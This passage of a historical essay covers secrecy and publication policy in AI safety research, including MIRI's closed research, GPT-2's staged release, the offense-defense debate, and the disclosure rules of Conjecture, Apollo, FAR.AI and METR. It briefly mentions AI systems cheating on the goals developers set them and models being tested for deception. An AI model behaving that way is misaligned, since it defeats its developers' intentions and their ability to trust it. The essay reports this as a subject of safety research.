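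Taylor replied that the rule against asking protected almost nothing. It concealed only who was working on a secret project, and MIRI could have let people say that they had one without saying what it was. She seems right about this rule, although her argument does not refute the general case for "need to know". Her broader complaint is harder to answer. Employees and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was justified without knowing what MIRI was protecting, and the secrecy kept them from finding out, so they had to trust the leaders.

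*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes how a central organisation might reconcile secrecy with collaboration by gathering the best researchers and sharing information openly among them but not with outsiders. Soares had wanted something similar when he proposed that researchers worry about danger when releasing work externally rather than when talking internally. According to Taylor, the new programme worked against that aim in its early years.

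The best testimony about the years after the announcement comes from Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, part-time for the second half. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), an online dialogue, he describes a small team that Soares loosely mentored, meeting him for about four hours a day in one week out of six. The project had a single "info bubble", and team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share his outside it. Because the project was meant to teach them to think like Soares, they found it very hard to separate his ideas from their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team, because he considered it too close to capabilities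 insights.

The team feared that MIRI's way of thinking would spread from safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. A team member later estimated, very roughly, a 15% chance that it was useful for capabilities and, if it was, a 15% chance that it would spread if the team was careful, or 50% if the team talked to lots of people. The overall risk was therefore about 2% with caution and 7.5% without. The same person would earlier have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the risk about 7% with caution and 22.5% without. The case for secrecy thus depended heavily on MIRI researchers' own guess about how good their unproven ideas were.

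Kwa came to think the team had been too cautious. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had predicted this loss of feedback in 2018. Kwa suggested reversing MIRI's default by working in public until the results start to look impressive, and then going private. That would suit a team with little to hide, but it is risky if the dangerous step comes early or all at once, which Kwa thought unlikely.

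Soares disputed part of this account too. He said his agreement was that the team owed confidentiality to Vivek Hebbar, one of its members, and to Hebbar's judgement, but he conceded that not everyone might have been told this. He also said he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, though he was far from confident that he did. Others noted that nobody had to work with him on these terms. But if a team misunderstands who can approve a release, it will probably withhold more than anyone intended.

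### Donors and research they could not see

In late 2019 an annual review of AI safety charities, written to help donors choose between them, objected that people cannot give money to an organisation just because it says it is doing good things. Donors could not see MIRI's private research, so they could not tell whether MIRI was keeping quiet to protect the world, had failed to produce anything worth publishing, had staff who enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or was hiding something bad. The reviewer did not doubt that MIRI's researchers were intelligent, but noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. The reviewer added that if MIRI hid its best research, the whole field would look less productive and attract fewer newcomers.

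A reader who had recommended donating to MIRI for years gave the fullest answer. The reader argued that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Most academics and companies took no interest, and the few outsiders who did engage mostly said they could not see why it would succeed, so donors had always had to judge MIRI by the quality of its general thinking. The reader added that MIRI had also been cautious about earlier results that turned out to be real, such as logical induction, so its caution was not evidence that it had found nothing. MIRI had also just told donors that its progress in 2019 was slower than it had hoped, which the reader thought it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to fool them.

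This answer is a better defence of MIRI's honesty than of its research. If outsiders hardly checked the public work, that is a reason to seek more checking. Publishing could also change a funder's mind. Readers recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until it saw the logical induction paper, and then made a substantial donation. MIRI's defender agreed with much of the criticism, calling the secrecy "pretty bad" for public debate and asking MIRI to write up at least a few clear results. One candidate was a result Soares had mentioned in 2018, when he said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. He said a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually", but readers were still waiting for it a year later.

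The MIRI-funded researcher offered donors a simpler rule, which was to judge an organisation by what it publishes and treat the rest as overhead. Donors can apply this rule without trusting anyone. But it gives no credit for secret work, so a charity that expects most of its value to come from such work will look worse than it believes it is.

### What became of the programme and the policy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the secret project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had also moved too slowly for a field that he believed faced a deadline. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was scaling back the programme and looking for new approaches. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue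 parts of the work.

One of the charity reviewer's explanations, that MIRI had produced nothing worth publishing, was therefore close to the truth for this programme. To its credit, MIRI reported the failure itself. When physicists or chemists publish a negative result, others can at least rule out that approach, but outsiders didn't learn what MIRI had tried, so another group could repeat the same mistakes.

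MIRI kept the policy after the programme failed. It said in the same update that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and that its public work was not representative of its research overall. It still published a considerable amount. Its public work in 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing how an agent relates to its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

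MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and publishing its increasingly gloomy views about AI. At the start of 2024 Bourgon, by then its chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. It had been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after the release of ChatGPT, and it now hoped that governments would agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. To achieve that it had to persuade people, which gave it strong reasons to publish, much as it had in its earliest years.

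MIRI's technical governance team has since put 23 reports, papers and policy comments on its website, dated from March 2024 to September 2026. They include a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and a survey of how AI systems cheat on the goals developers set them. The team released one paper, on checking how computing power is used, specifically to get criticism that would improve the design. MIRI had largely gone without such criticism on its secret work. Another paper covers the legal obstacles to licensing AI models and classifying AI research in the United States. Yudkowsky and Soares also published a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which readers have to buy.

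In late 2025, a donor commenting on MIRI's fundraising post asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, with at least the working hours and general type of any project too dangerous to describe. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, replied that people overestimated how much the fear of speeding up AI affected what MIRI left unpublished. MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier because of that fear, but he said it did not publish full lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. The donor answered that other charities with changing projects manage to explain themselves. Sabien's reply partly supports the reviewer's earlier worry, since safety was not the only reason MIRI withheld information from donors.

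### Learning from a single case

When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. The data come from one organisation, and other changes it made in the same period could also have affected the results. MIRI took up a new and very speculative research programme, hired engineers as well as mathematicians, and in 2020 moved many of its staff to the countryside because of the pandemic.

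The nearest thing to a comparison between published and secret research comes from within MIRI. Sabien called its older, mostly published work on the theory of agents a "slam dunk". He said that the big secret research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing. The difference shouldn't be credited to openness, because the projects involved different problems and MIRI chose the secret one as a long shot. Outsiders could also read and build on the published work, which gave it many more chances to look successful.

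The case shows that an AI safety charity can keep most of its research private for at least two years and still hire people and raise millions of dollars, if a large funder supports it. Kwa's experience shows that secrecy can deprive researchers of outside criticism, and that this can keep them on a project they would otherwise have left. It is unknown whether the secrecy prevented any harm. It could have done so only if the withheld work contained something that could speed up AI, and MIRI could not prove that it did without releasing the work.

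A better test would need several groups working on similar problems under different rules. Other organisations did write their own rules, including Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its internal policy on dangerous information. MIRI could also publish the notes from its failed programme, if it now considers them harmless. Outsiders could then judge whether the ideas were ever dangerous, and whether a critic who saw them in 2018 would have found the flaw before MIRI spent years on them.

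## 2019 to 2021: GPT-2 and whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Less than three months after MIRI made secrecy its default, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. OpenAI had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text taken from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more in plausible English, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

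OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses of GPT-2, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. Because of these concerns, OpenAI released only a technical paper and a smaller model with about 8% of the parameters on 14 February, and withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but hoped to keep their number small at first so that the field had time to discuss the implications. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right.

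In May OpenAI changed the plan to a staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and watch for misuse in between, while selected partners studied the biggest versions in private.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes of the model |
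| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The last stage came on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size copy. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, chose not to release the large model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and decided, after talking to many people, to keep it private. In an *Addendum* he conceded that the model might not generate text well, but thought it could still help someone create one that did.

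Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, took the opposite view. They published their copy of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could easily make one too. As with the fission papers in 1939, one refusal to withhold work undid everyone else's restraint. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

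### What the monitoring found

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no actual cases. This is little evidence of how dangerous the full model was, because the public did not have it until the day of that report. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The partners' experiments were more informative. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, so the 72% partly reflects human selection. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between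 the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to write propaganda for those ideologies.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector misjudges 5% of posts of either kind. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by real people. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 990.

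### The charge of publicity-seeking

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academics who work on language processing as largely negative. Some of them said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media coverage. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt. Matt Gardner complained, in remarks reprinted by The Next Web, that OpenAI had shown journalists the results early, on condition that they all published on the same day, while no researcher that he knew of had seen the large model.

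OpenAI maintained that it was running an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said that the field would need many past examples of such decisions before anyone built AI with general abilities, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. He had defended MIRI's secrecy in much the same way the year before.

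Both sides may have been right. The February announcement invited people to apply for jobs, and a laboratory that mainly wanted advice from researchers could have shown them the model before showing it to the press. But a publicity stunt would not have required nine months of partner studies and detection work. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own model, Grover, in stages, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

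Cohen argued, more practically, that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's results partly support him, since detectors trained on the larger models' text were more accurate and robust. However, OpenAI had publicly released samples of that text in May without releasing the model.

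GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a similar model from scratch at around $20 and noted that much larger models were openly available. Holding GPT-2 back for nine months could not have prevented either development. Clark later recalled a traders' saying that being right about the future is of little use if you get the timing wrong.

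### Kinds of hazard and kinds of release

Most of the public argument was about whether OpenAI should release the model. Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone tried to break that question into smaller ones in two papers that year. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* applies Bostrom's concepts of data hazards and attention hazards to machine learning, where the dangerous details may be code or a trained model. It adds product hazards, finished software that someone with almost no technical skill can use to do harm.

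The remedies can conflict. A researcher who worries about giving fraudsters ideas should say little to journalists about voice cloning, but telephone companies may not pay for defences until the public is alarmed. OpenAI ran into this problem in February 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 model and drew a great deal of attention to the idea behind it.

For a capability to do lasting damage, malicious people must know about it, be able to use it, and find it worthwhile. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. A lack of misuse so far doesn't show that a technique is harmless, because it may still be at an early step in this process. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the last part of the process a ratchet, because nobody can recall an easy-to-use tool once it has spread.

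One paper divides release decisions into content, timing and distribution. OpenAI varied all three with GPT-2 by publishing its research paper before the full model, releasing larger versions over nine months, and giving partners early access. It could also have fixed a date in advance, reviewed the decision every two months, or waited for an event such as someone else publishing a copy. None of these options solves what the paper on release decisions calls the slow drip problem, in which research often advances so gradually that no single paper is clearly the dangerous one.

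Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that people who disagree about openness often share values but hold different beliefs about the facts. They may disagree about how large the risks are, whether restrictions work, or how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. The disagreement about timing explains a good deal about the GPT-2 dispute. If you expect dangerous systems soon, it makes sense to practise restricting release with a fairly harmless one, and evidence that GPT-2 did no damage won't change your mind.

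### Attackers, defenders and two examples

Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in that field means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan replied that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, published his team's language model in full immediately, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to guard against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether the comparison with security holds.

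They model whether publishing a result gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people trying to stop them. For example, one researcher might discover a flaw in a popular web browser that lets criminals take over a computer, while another might invent a method for producing convincing fake news articles.

Publishing a result gives attackers little if they would have found it themselves or learned it from one another. Software always has flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so some criminals may well already know about the browser flaw. A government's propaganda agency might also employ people who could invent the fake-text method. But most fraudsters could not, and many more people can follow a published method than could have invented it.

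Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the popular argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. Because every group can say this, Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. The advice resembles a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It works well for writing a common rule, but it is harder for a single laboratory to follow when its rivals are about to publish, because its restraint would protect nobody.

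Attackers also have to understand the result and be able to apply it. Publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". A ready-made attack program for the browser flaw would put almost anyone in that zone. With the fake-text method, who benefits depends on what the researcher releases. The idea mostly helps strong researchers, the code helps weaker programmers, and the trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. By this reasoning, OpenAI's first release withheld GPT-2 mainly from people short of money or skill, while a well-funded state could have worked from the paper.

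How much publishing helps defenders also depends on what they already know and what they could discover themselves. A browser's maker probably doesn't know about a newly found security flaw, so a report of it is valuable. Fake news is the obvious misuse of a text generator, so a warning about it adds little. The defenders may also be companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could have found the method without help.

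The two cases differ most in what defenders can do next. The browser's maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Fake text exploits the way people normally read and trust one another, which a software update can't change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

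Detection is a limited defence against fake articles and cloned voices. The paper on Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, found that discarding the articles a detector caught left a set that was harder to detect. A system for spotting cloned voices might have to monitor everyone's calls.

Some critics expected people to adapt to text generators on their own. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compares them to Photoshop, which lost most of its power to deceive once everyone knew that photographs could be altered. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that constant suspicion is a burden, and that people who learn to distrust false articles may also stop believing true ones.

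"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Publishing habits from one field can go badly wrong in another. In 2003, for example, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Any fix was expensive because owners would have had to change their lock systems, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

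The model lists factors to consider but does not weight them, so two careful people could use it and reach opposite answers about GPT-2. It also covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that the other benefits of open science could still outweigh a loss of security, so finding that publication would reduce security is not enough to justify withholding a paper.

Their most practical advice is to judge a line of research by what it is likely to lead to. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its output was hard to control, but within months researchers had built models that could write an article to fit a given headline.

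### Who would apply the rules

Any new norm would need an organisation to run it. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that biology has specialist bodies that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has centres that manage the disclosure of flaws. AI had no equivalent of either in 2019. They wanted conferences, journals, universities and companies to try different rules and compare the results.

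The Partnership on AI, a coalition that included OpenAI, had already begun to explore this. In March 2019 the two organisations held a dinner at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an invented breakthrough. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reports a survey of 20 AI researchers, which it calls unscientific. Some of the researchers thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

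The coalition then ran a longer project on publication norms, which led to six recommendations in 2021. According to the Partnership on AI, they are directed at individual researchers, at the leaders of research organisations, and at conferences and journals. No central body would decide for everyone. The project had considered what each group could do:

- Authors could assess their own work with a list of questions and describe its possible harms as well as its benefits, although few of them have any training in risk assessment.
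- Institutions could review papers before release, with a quick route for low-risk work.
- Conferences could ask for a discussion of risks as a condition of acceptance, perhaps in a private document so as not to give anyone ideas.

Of the three, institutions have the most power to stop a release, since an employer can forbid it. A conference can only reject the paper, and the authors can still post it on arXiv. The rules can also conflict. A team that withholds training data it considers too dangerous to publish might have its paper rejected by a conference that requires open data.

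The Partnership also found a practical problem with copying computer security's disclosure practices. A person who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software can tell Microsoft, but it is unclear whom to tell about a new way of making fake videos, because the weakness is in human eyesight. Looking for the right people could reveal that the method exists.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader social impact of their work, good and bad. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, examined three experiments: these impact statements, the staged release of GPT-2, and the online platform through which OpenAI gave access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, and also drew on blog posts and Twitter.

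The dissertation describes some minor successes and slow progress overall. People who tried to change how researchers share their work met resistance from colleagues and institutions. Shevlane argues that this is because scientific publishing exists to let researchers check and build on each other's results. Once a paper is out, its authors can ask for a citation but have no say over who uses the idea, so there is little basis for rules about risk. Staged release depended on cooperation from every group able to copy the model. With GPT-3, OpenAI relied less on other people's restraint, because it kept the model and controlled access to it. Authors wrote their own impact statements and had an incentive to avoid controversial topics.

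Interviews are a good way to learn why researchers cooperated or refused, but they can't show whether any of the three experiments prevented harm. Shevlane did not try to establish how serious the risks were or who should govern AI research. Shevlane had already argued for caution in the paper with Dafoe.

Staged release had mixed results for later developers. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that someone leaked the weights 12 days later, which cut the testing period short. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. OpenAI had picked its own partners for GPT-2, and auditors chosen by a developer may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering findings.

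Shevlane and Dafoe's central claim is harder to test, because doing so would require comparing misuse after open and restricted releases of similar work. In 2026, the participants in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* still listed comparisons of open and closed approaches among the research they wanted done.

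## 2021 to 2024: written publication policies at safety non-profits and start-ups

Several AI safety organisations founded after the GPT-2 dispute wrote policies for deciding what to publish. Conjecture, a London start-up, published its internal rules in July 2022. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, described its own rules a year later. Both planned to publish some work and withhold the rest, so they had to consider both the benefits and the risks of publishing.

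### Why publish at all

Apollo Research (2023) gave three reasons for publishing its research. Doing so would help other researchers make progress, let AI companies build Apollo's tools into their own models, and expose the work to criticism.

The second reason probably matters most for a small safety group. Such a group doesn't train the most powerful models, so its methods protect nobody until a developer uses them. It could brief the largest companies' safety teams in private, but it would miss developers it didn't know about and companies that didn't exist yet.

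Criticism is especially valuable to groups that test models, because a company can easily dismiss a test that no outsider has examined. Officials also need to check the work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research promises policy proposals "grounded in strong scientific evidence". Officials can check that promise only by reading the evidence, and they are more likely to read it if it is free.

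Publishing also helps with hiring. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that papers affect researchers' job offers, salaries and reputations, so a laboratory that lets its staff publish can attract better people. In one job advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, Apollo had to recruit for work it was withholding. It said it had a new approach to studying the inner workings of models but was not discussing it publicly "due to potential infohazard concerns", and told applicants to expect daily work much like that of existing public projects. Donors, such as MIRI's supporters, face a similar problem when an organisation publishes little.

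An organisation could act on all these reasons one paper at a time, but a standing commitment helps when someone else wants a result withheld. An evaluator that has publicly promised to protect its right to publish can refuse a contract that restricts publication without singling out the client. Readers also have less reason to suspect that it has withheld unfavourable results.

### What charity law requires

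American charities also have a tax reason to publish. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, exempts scientific organisations from income tax only if they serve the public interest. The IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019) gives three ways for research to qualify:

- The charity makes the results available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis", so that it doesn't favour particular people or firms.
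- It does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- It directs the research towards benefiting the public, for example by seeking a cure for a disease or by publishing the findings where interested people can get them.

A charity can qualify for tax exemption without publishing all its research. Work done for the government may still reach the public. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* concerned a charity that did social science research for government agencies, and the agencies normally cleared over 90% of the material in its reports for release.

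The IRS is stricter when a company pays for the research and wants it kept secret. Under *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), a charity relying on publication to qualify may delay it for as long as the sponsor reasonably needs to secure patents. It may not withhold results to keep a sponsor's process secret, or delay publication while the sponsor postpones a patent application to control the timing. A patent is not enough, and the charity must also publish substantially all the useful information about the results. If it breaks these rules, the IRS treats the project as a business unrelated to its charitable purpose, and the income is normally taxable.

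Neither document covers a charity that withholds its own results for fear of misuse. Such a charity could argue that withholding benefits the public, since the regulation's types of public-benefit research are only examples. It could also seek exemption as an educational or charitable body. But an organisation can't qualify as scientific if it owns more than an insubstantial part of the patents, processes or formulae from its research and keeps them from the public. This could be a problem for a charity that keeps many training methods secret. MIRI has remained tax-exempt through years of mostly private research, though this doesn't show that the IRS ever considered the question.

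The rule for universities in England and Wales is more direct. The Charity Commission says in *Research by Higher Education Institutions* that charitable research producing useful knowledge "must be disseminated". When a company sponsors the work, the university should normally release the results within six months of finishing, and longer delays need stronger justification. If few people would be interested, a university may limit access to those with sufficient reason to study the material, provided it catalogues the material and makes its existence known. Registering a patent is enough in some circumstances, unlike in the United States.

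The Charity Commission gives no explicit exception for dangerous findings, but it says that public benefit must be weighed against harm. This gives a university some basis for withholding a hazardous detail.

These rules don't require open access, so a charity can satisfy the Commission while selling its reports, as long as the price doesn't shut out too much of the public.

### What four organisations promise

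EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers, comes closest to promising free access. It describes its work as "releasing what the rest of the field needs to study" AI systems. It releases models and training data as well as papers. It coordinates its projects mainly on a public chat server, where outsiders can watch researchers at work.

FAR.AI, a Californian research non-profit, does paid work for AI companies, so it has had to settle what those companies can stop it from publishing. On its page *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it keeps the right to publish insights that reveal no confidential information and has "turned down contracts that restrict our rights". It may withhold a result to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a flaw before anyone has fixed it, but not to protect a particular company from competition. Bostrom's definition of an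 information hazard lacks this exclusion, so it could cover a firm's lost profits. To protect its independence, FAR.AI limits income from commercial AI developers to 10% of its revenue.

That right has a large exception, because FAR.AI signs confidentiality agreements and says it is often unable to comment on work such as testing a model before release. It promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on models that are already public. A company could therefore keep FAR.AI's test results private, but could not stop FAR.AI from criticising the released model using other evidence.

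METR, the non-profit evaluator, also depends on companies for access to unreleased models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which cover its model access, relationships with laboratories, policy work and funding. In its public commitment on impartiality, METR says it will disclose in its company assessments any conflict of interest it has been unable to remove, which is narrower than a promise to publish results. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to disclose its findings to outsiders in its early trials with companies.

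Apollo Research comes closest to a promise to publish. In 2023 it promised "an active effort to publish everything we deem safe to publish", but said it would classify every new project as secret. Anyone who wanted to open up a project would have to justify it, and the director would decide after consulting whoever proposed the project. In November 2025 Apollo still gave new projects the highest level of protection, and said it redacted sensitive information from its publications. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It was also setting up a team to sell safety products, which gives it more commercial reasons for secrecy.

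### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private as a student, helped found both EleutherAI and Conjecture. When Conjecture announced in 2022 that it would not disclose its research by default, a reader asked whether this was a change of mind. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never promised to release everything and would not, for example, release an unprecedentedly large model. But he said that an open community had a limited ability to contain information.

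EleutherAI says its server "does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers, and collaborators", so strangers may already have read an idea by the time someone notices that it is dangerous. At a company with a fixed staff, Leahy could set a rule that gave people time to think before they shared anything.

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI, such as a new technique for training models faster. Staff may not even reveal that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a published technique for this purpose, because this could draw others' attention to it. Harm to the company's reputation is not a reason for secrecy under the policy.

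The policy sorts projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, which may include outsiders | Every project member must agree, with a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
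| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes it can never be taken back |

Leahy, the coordinator, has access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader choose its secrecy level at the start. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. Changing a public or private project to secret is discouraged, partly because the change could attract attention, and whoever proposes it must justify it.

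Researchers may tell colleagues that they are working on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, people without a need to know don't learn how many secret projects exist. If someone asks directly, staff should say they are following a secrecy policy and explain why. This is close to the arrangement Jessica Taylor thought MIRI should have used.

A team member who wants to share a secret with someone else first talks to the project leader, then gives the whole team a chance to object. Leahy decides if anyone objects. He can also veto sharing that nobody objected to, though he is supposed to do so only when he knows something the team doesn't. Leahy also judges whether a leak was intentional, in which case the employee is dismissed. If he is the suspect, the next executive in line makes that judgement, possibly with outside reviewers.

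Conjecture justified such tight rules partly with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is only 21%. The same arithmetic makes publication difficult when several people can each veto it. One reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to make public as more people know it. Another feared that a busy coordinator could delay a project for months. A third noted that Conjecture had described a process but gave little guidance on which ideas are hazardous, so the policy still depends heavily on Leahy's judgement.

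### Wasil and colleagues' proposals for AI laboratories

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues looked to biology, computer security and nuclear technology for better methods. Conjecture was the only AI laboratory they knew of that had disclosed an internal information-sharing policy of this kind. Anthropic had a formal review procedure for difficult cases but had published less of it.

The other fields had more developed rules, but enforcement was often weak. In 2011 an American advisory board asked scientists to remove key methods from a paper on making a dangerous bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then paused such experiments for about a year while officials worked on safety standards, but *Science* eventually published the article. The board could only advise, and some scientists had said they would have published other work whatever it recommended. Scientists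 who found a new type of botulinum toxin left its genetic sequence out of their paper and shared it with colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. This was possible because the sequence was easy to separate from the finding and it was clear who needed it.

The first of Wasil and colleagues' three recommendations was a review board with at least one member each from a laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim papers, pick out the few that mattered, and advise the leadership to publish, withhold or cut them. Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten full reviews, so the workload looked manageable. A more serious problem is that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a release their bosses wanted. Wasil and colleagues left each laboratory to decide whether the board's decisions would be binding.

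The second was a questionnaire for researchers to complete before a major release. One question asked them to imagine that the release had led to a catastrophe and describe what might have happened. Surgical checklists have reduced deaths, but they consist mostly of well-defined steps. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that AI risks are less straightforward, and that researchers might treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they had already made.

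Under the third proposal, called responsive release, a team writes up a risky finding, gives the paper a secure timestamp and stores it in an encrypted archive with a statement of why it is private. When another group publishes something similar, the team releases its paper and can show that it had the result earlier. If nobody does so within a set time, the team may publish anyway. Robert Hooke similarly protected his claim to a law about springs in the seventeenth century by publishing it as an anagram.

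Szilard's 1939 plan also separated credit from publication, but it collapsed when Joliot refused to join. Responsive release doesn't need everyone to agree, because one group's publication frees the others to publish. It would work less well if every laboratory adopted it. Several teams could then hold the same result, each waiting for another to publish first until the time limit expired. The later papers might also get less credit despite their timestamps, and safety findings would reach other researchers more slowly.

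Wasil and colleagues also suggested studying how information moves inside a laboratory. They calculated that if each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, a leak is 92% likely when 500 people know it. They gave the likelihood for 100 people as 60%, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks the secret. The chance of a leak is 39%. The correction doesn't affect their point that fewer people should know.

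### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Leahy considered it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on aligning current systems would produce ideas for making them more capable. Making a model do what its user wants also makes it a better product. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. Christiano saw it as a basic step towards AI systems that do what people intend.

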